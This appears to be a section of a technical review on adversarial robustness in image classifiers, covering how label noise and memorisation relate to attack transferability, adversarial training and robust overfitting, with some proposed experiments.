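A surrogate's own robustness can also affect how well its attacks transfer, but the evidence is mixed. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found that training surrogates to resist very small perturbations of ImageNet images raised the share of attacks that made a VGG16 predict a chosen wrong class from 40.0% to 78.8%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger transfer attacks on ImageNet. However, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates and found no consistent relationship between their robustness and how well their attacks transferred. If memorising noisy labels makes a surrogate less robust, it could therefore change how well the surrogate's attacks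 transfer, even if the target has no matching weakness.

### The missing comparison

To test this directly, an experimenter would train several networks on the original CIFAR-10 labels and several more after randomly flipping some of the labels. Some of the noisy-label networks would be trained on the same wrong labels, and others on different wrong labels at the same noise level. The experimenter would then attack each network with adversarial examples crafted on each of the others.

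The sets of wrong labels should not overlap. If two random draws each flip 20% of the 50,000 labels, about 2,000 images will be mislabelled in both, and about 220 of those will have the same wrong label. Using a separate group of 10,000 images for each set avoids this.

The table shows what each of four hypotheses predicts. Each cell compares attack success rates on images that all the networks classify correctly without an attack.

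| Hypothesis | White-box attack: noisy target against clean target | Clean surrogate: noisy target against clean target | Noisy surrogate and noisy target: same against different wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised labels do not affect vulnerability | Same | Same | Same |
| They create weaknesses specific to the training labels | Higher | About the same | Higher with the same labels |
| They create weaknesses specific to one network | Higher | About the same | Same |
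| They make networks weaker in general, for example by moving every class boundary closer to the images | Higher | Higher | About the same |

The last column gives the cleanest comparison because the surrogates and targets all have the same noise level and should have about the same accuracy, so only the match between their wrong labels differs. Attacks from a noisy surrogate on a clean target would be less informative, because the label-smoothing results suggest that they would transfer poorly under any of the four hypotheses.

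More than one hypothesis could be true, and a small effect would be easy to miss. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500 images that every model classifies correctly. At that sample size, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for 5,000 images. The test would also need models trained from several random initialisations for each set of labels, since *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) treats even the surrogate's starting parameters as a possible influence on transfer.

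Repeating the attacks on checkpoints saved before the networks fitted the wrong labels would show whether memorisation was responsible. At that stage, sharing the same wrong labels should not affect how well attacks carry over between networks. If it did, the networks might have learned some pattern in the labels, which is unlikely with random flips but quite possible with human mistakes.

Shared features could still hide the effect, since ordinary PGD already transferred between Nakkiran's networks 52% to 82% of the time. An experimenter could use his attack to avoid this, by attacking a noisy-label network while using ten clean-label networks to steer the perturbations away from anything they respond to. The resulting perturbations should mostly exploit weaknesses that the clean-label networks lack. If they fooled new networks trained on the same wrong labels, but not new networks trained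 on different wrong labels, memorised labels would be the likely cause.

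## What adversarial training shows about fitting wrong labels

Adversarial training means training a network on perturbed images so that it learns to resist attack. Networks trained this way usually memorise fewer wrong labels, but the reduction can be small, and most of their robustness seems to come from something else.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss L small on the training images. Adversarial training makes it small on the most harmful version of each image that an attacker could produce. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

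min over θ of Σᵢ [ max L(f_θ(xᵢ′), yᵢ) ]

Here f_θ is the network, yᵢ is the given label, and each maximum is over all images xᵢ′ within the perturbation budget ε of the training image xᵢ. Nobody can calculate that maximum exactly for a deep network, so each training step approximates it:

1. Run PGD against the current network, often for ten steps, to perturb a batch of images.
2. Update θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping their original labels.

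A common variant called TRADES uses the label only for the unaltered image. It minimises L(f_θ(x), y) + β × max D(f_θ(x), f_θ(x′)), where D measures how much the network's predictions for x and x′ differ, and β sets the weight of this difference.

To fit a wrong label under either method, a network has to predict that label everywhere within ε of the mislabelled image. An artificial classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled points would do badly at this. Wrong labels should therefore be harder to fit, but each one the network does fit gives an attacker a larger misclassified region to target.

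### The wrong labels that robust networks miss

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. A normally trained network fitted every label. A network trained adversarially with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels.

Almost every label the robust network missed was randomised, but it still fitted most of the randomised labels. About 9,000 labels were randomised, and about 8,100 of those would be wrong if they were drawn from all ten classes. Even if all 994 labels the robust network missed were wrong, it would still have memorised about 88% of the wrong labels, compared with 100% for the ordinary network.

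Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Ordinary networks had also fitted these wrong labels, while adversarially trained networks had not. But the researchers seem to have found the images by looking at training images whose given labels the adversarially trained networks failed to predict. If so, the comparison was almost bound to give this result.

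Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, ran a broader test, flipping 20% or 40% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and training networks for 100 epochs. By the end, ordinary networks fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones, while adversarially trained networks fitted far fewer of the wrong ones. On MNIST, the adversarially trained networks were about as accurate on test images as if all the labels had been correct. On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels lowered their test accuracy somewhat.

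Their explanation is that adversarial training smooths the network's predictions. Each correctly labelled image pushes the network to predict the same label for all nearby points. Correct images outnumber wrong ones, so it is hard to train the network to predict "dog" in a small region surrounded by correctly labelled cats. To support this, they sampled 100 points around each mislabelled CIFAR-10 image and found that adversarially trained networks were much less certain there than ordinary ones.

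Zhu and colleagues use the same idea to detect wrong labels. For each training image, they count the PGD steps needed to make an adversarially trained network predict something other than the given label. Wrongly labelled images usually need few steps or none. The count separated them from correctly labelled images better than the loss did, especially when 40% of labels were changed to a neighbouring class.

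The attack moves the prediction for these easily flipped images away from a wrong label and may well restore the true class, so the images are not vulnerabilities in the usual sense. A count of zero means only that the network never fitted the label. The method therefore works partly because adversarial training has already limited memorisation.

### Rare images and lost accuracy

A low step count can also mean that an image is unusual. Zhu and colleagues found low counts for oddly shaped digits and animals against confusing backgrounds. Adversarial training also has trouble with such images, and Sanyal and colleagues argue that this is partly why it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the original CIFAR-10 labels with ℓ2 budgets of different sizes. The last column below is calculated from their training accuracies.

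| Training budget | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 1,385 |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 6,985 |

Northcutt and colleagues confirmed that 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong. If the training labels have the same error rate, about 270 of them are wrong. Then at least 1,100 of the images missed at the smaller budget and at least 6,700 of those missed at the larger budget must be correctly labelled.

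Many of the missed images had high memorisation scores. Sanyal and colleagues also found pairs of nearly identical unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, that the ordinary network classified correctly and the robust network got wrong. A network can't distinguish a rare cat from a mislabelled dog using a single odd-looking image labelled "cat", so a method that discourages memorisation will tend to stop it from fitting either.

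Small networks apparently lack the capacity to learn some images robustly, so rarity is not the only reason that robust networks miss them. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six training methods, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified when each was at its most robust. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the large WRN-34-10. The labels were the same for every design, so most of the images that the small networks missed were not mislabelled.

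### Robust networks can memorise random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial training prevents memorisation altogether. They replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained a large network, WRN-28-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Standard adversarial training failed to fit the labels under any settings they tried, but TRADES fitted nearly 100% of them, even when PGD perturbed the training images.

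Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute standard adversarial training's failure to fit random labels, which TRADES can fit, to unstable gradients. In standard adversarial training, a small change to the parameters also changes the perturbed images, so the direction of the next update can shift abruptly. TRADES avoids much of this instability because it first fits the unaltered images and only later learns to give nearby perturbed images the same labels. When the researchers added a loss on unaltered images to standard adversarial training and gradually phased it out, the modified method also fitted the random labels.

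So a network can memorise completely meaningless labels and still resist perturbations of its training images. Its predictions are stable around each training image, but it has learned nothing that would help it classify a new one.

The result also complicates the smoothing explanation. A network can predict different labels throughout the neighbourhoods of two images only if those neighbourhoods don't overlap. Since TRADES could fit almost every random label, few CIFAR-10 images can be within 16/255 of each other. Correctly labelled images therefore can't smooth away a wrong label just by surrounding the mislabelled image in pixel space. The smoothing probably depends on the network treating images with similar features alike.

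### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often become less robust if training continues for too long, a problem called robust overfitting that Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. Accuracy under attack keeps rising on training images, but on test images it peaks and then falls. The fall usually begins shortly after the first cut in the learning rate.

Dong, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, the fixed collection of attacks, fell from 47.7% at its most robust epoch to 41.8% at the end, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 83.8% to 84.8%. The attack success rate rose from 43% to 51%, and mistakes on unaltered images can't explain the increase.

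They attribute robust overfitting to the memorisation of "one-hot" labels, which give one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Some images lie close to a class boundary, so the network should not be certain about every perturbed version of them, but late in training it learns to be. Two observations support this explanation. Robust overfitting did not occur with small perturbation budgets, which produce fewer ambiguous images. Two independently trained networks also largely agreed on which images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to come from the images themselves.

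This is broader than memorising wrong labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues say they are not claiming that CIFAR-10's own labels are wrong, and they contrast their account with Sanyal and colleagues' on this point. Lin uses the term "over-memorisation" for a similar late stage of adversarial training, when the network becomes highly confident about the original and perturbed versions of the same image at once.

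Lee and Chung offer a theory of how fitting correct labels could do this damage. In their model, one patch of each image carries a robust feature that identifies the class, and the other patches contain random noise. The network cannot represent the feature in some images. Training still pushes it to label those images confidently, so it memorises their noise, which eventually overpowers the robust feature it learned from the other images.

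The theory concerns adversarial distillation, where a "student" network learns to match the probabilities supplied by a robust "teacher" network. The student memorises noise if the teacher is confident about images the student can't learn, but not if the teacher is uncertain about them. This could explain why a more robust teacher sometimes produces a less robust student. In Lee and Chung's experiments, the teacher's uncertainty on these images predicted the student's robustness well.

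### When the image changes but the label stays the same

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training creates its own label noise. A perturbed cat picture keeps the label "cat", although the perturbation may have made it look less like a cat. If the correct probability of "cat" falls from 100% to 90% for every perturbed cat, then labelling them all "cat" is, by their definition, equivalent to having 10% of the labels wrong. They prove that this mismatch grows with the perturbation budget, as long as the budget is not too large, and with the ambiguity of the original images.

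To test the effect of the perturbed images separately from the rest of adversarial training, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a robust network, and then trained a new network on the fixed results in the ordinary way. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the new network's test error fell and then rose. This didn't happen with unaltered images, or with random Gaussian noise strong enough to cause a similar test error. Poor image quality alone therefore doesn't explain the overfitting.

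It is less clear whether the inherited labels are wrong. A person would still call nearly all of these pictures cats, so the labels are not wrong in the way that flipped or mistaken labels are. The proof for real networks also assumes that a robust network's predicted probabilities are close to the correct ones. The guarantee for that assumption is useful only if many training images share each small region of the input space. If every image has its own region, the guarantee allows an error larger than the largest one possible. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem. It fits with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that perturbations contain faint patterns from other classes, which would conflict with the inherited label.

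Li, Yu and colleagues built a training method on a similar idea in *Soften to Defend* (2024). It replaces each one-hot label with a mixture of that label and a running average of the network's own predictions for the original and perturbed images. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels redrawn at random. A network trained on one-hot labels eventually fitted nearly all the labels. With softened labels, training accuracy stayed at or below the share of labels that had not been redrawn, and test accuracy kept rising.

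This is one of the few methods shown both to limit memorisation of deliberately added wrong labels and to improve robustness. But the robustness results come from networks trained on the original labels, so they don't show that avoiding wrong labels caused the improvement.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiLIn* that adding wrong labels to adversarial training can make networks less vulnerable to attack, the opposite of what we would expect if wrong labels made networks vulnerable. Their method flips randomly chosen labels at the start of each epoch, beginning with 5% of them. Whenever accuracy under attack declines on a separate validation set, the method raises the share, up to a maximum of 40% or 60%.

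NoiLIn flips labels differently in every epoch, so the network has no fixed set of wrong labels to memorise. It should therefore memorise few of them, even though the noise level is high. This means NoiLIn is not a counterexample to the idea that memorising wrong labels causes vulnerability.

The effect of flipped labels also depends on where they enter the training step. Using them to update the network reduced robust overfitting, but using them only to create the perturbations made the network less robust. This is because PGD then pushed images away from a class they did not belong to, often deeper into their true class, so the resulting images were hardly adversarial.

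The table compares four ways of limiting robust overfitting. For each, it gives a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack, first at the most robust epoch and then at the end of training. All the models were trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Study | Change to training | Standard adversarial training | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | Penalise departures from the network's average past predictions | 47.7%, then 41.8% | 50.6%, then 49.6% |
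| Dong, Liu and Shang | Use a robust network's adjusted probabilities as labels | 47.4%, then 41.4% | 49.1%, then 48.8% |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Soften labels with the network's own predictions | 47.7%, then 40.2% | 51.2%, then 50.2% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Flip different labels in each epoch | 48.1%, then 43.3% | 48.7%, then 47.9% |

All four changes removed most of the late decline, but they raised the peak by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. Each makes it harder for the network to fit a fixed one-hot label with high confidence. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so the gains are unlikely to come only from gradients that mislead the attacks.

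Lower confidence alone is not enough. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried ordinary label smoothing, which on average resembles random flipping, and accuracy under AutoAttack still fell by 3.5 to 5.2 points. They suggest that changing the labels in each epoch gives the network more varied training data, but say they can't fully explain why their method works.

Dong, Xu and colleagues also tried Co-teaching, in which two networks choose likely clean examples for each other to train on and exclude the rest. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by only 1.1 points, from 49.6% to 48.5%. This is more direct evidence that fitting the excluded examples does harm, though many of them were probably correctly labelled.

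### Overfitting that leaves robustness intact

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) study adversarially trained linear classifiers that separate two clusters of points. They prove that, under moderate perturbations, such a classifier can fit noisy training data completely and still come close to the lowest possible adversarial error.

That seems to contradict Hao and Zhang, who proved that benign overfitting destroys robustness in linear regression. But a regression model is penalised for every change in its output, whereas a classifier fails only if the change is large enough to alter the predicted class. If the true difference between the classes is strong enough, a classifier can fit some noise and still be robust.

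Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extend this kind of result to a simplified vision transformer. One patch of each image contains a signal of strength ‖μ‖ that identifies the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise. If the training set is large enough for the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and the attacker's budget per patch, τ, is small enough compared with ‖μ‖, adversarial training brings the training loss under attack close to zero. The adversarial error on new images is then at most

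exp(−C × d × SNR² × (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where d is the number of values in a patch and C is a constant. The bound weakens as the attack gets stronger. With a budget half as large as the signal, the exponent is a quarter of what it would be without an attack. Once the budget equals the signal, every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 25%.

The labels in this model are all correct, and "noise" refers to the irrelevant patches, so the theorem does not directly address memorising wrong labels. It does show that a classifier can reach near-perfect training accuracy under attack and still be robust on new images, and that robustness depends on the strength of the signal as well as the amount of fitting.

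### Cause or by-product?

Most of the robustness that adversarial training provides can't come from memorising fewer wrong labels. At a budget of 8/255, PGD fooled Nakkiran's ordinary ResNet18s almost every time, while AutoAttack fooled Dong, Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 on only 43% of the images it classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has too few wrong labels to account for that difference. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network still fitted most of the random labels. When Becker and colleagues sharply reduced memorisation without adversarial training, PGD's success rate fell by only about one percentage point.

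Adversarial training reduces memorisation mainly as a by-product of requiring stable predictions around every image. This requirement makes it hard to fit labels that differ from those of similar images, whether they are wrong or merely unusual.

Memorisation probably causes some of the loss of robustness later in training. Four methods that interfere with it prevented most robust overfitting, using the same images and network design. The effect is about five to eight points of accuracy under AutoAttack, much smaller than the benefit of adversarial training itself. Most of the labels involved are correct. The methods also change the network's confidence and the variety of its training data, so they don't completely isolate the effect of memorisation.

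Wrong labels could still add to the harm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Alayrac and colleagues that wrong labels in the training set reduced both ordinary accuracy and robustness under adversarial training, with a smaller effect on robustness. TRADES would allow a more direct test because networks trained with it can fit random labels. An experimenter could flip 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, then use TRADES to train one group of networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and another group on only the 80% of images with untouched labels. Since both groups would see the same correctly labelled images, the fitted wrong labels would be the likely cause if the first group were easier to attack on images that both groups classified correctly.
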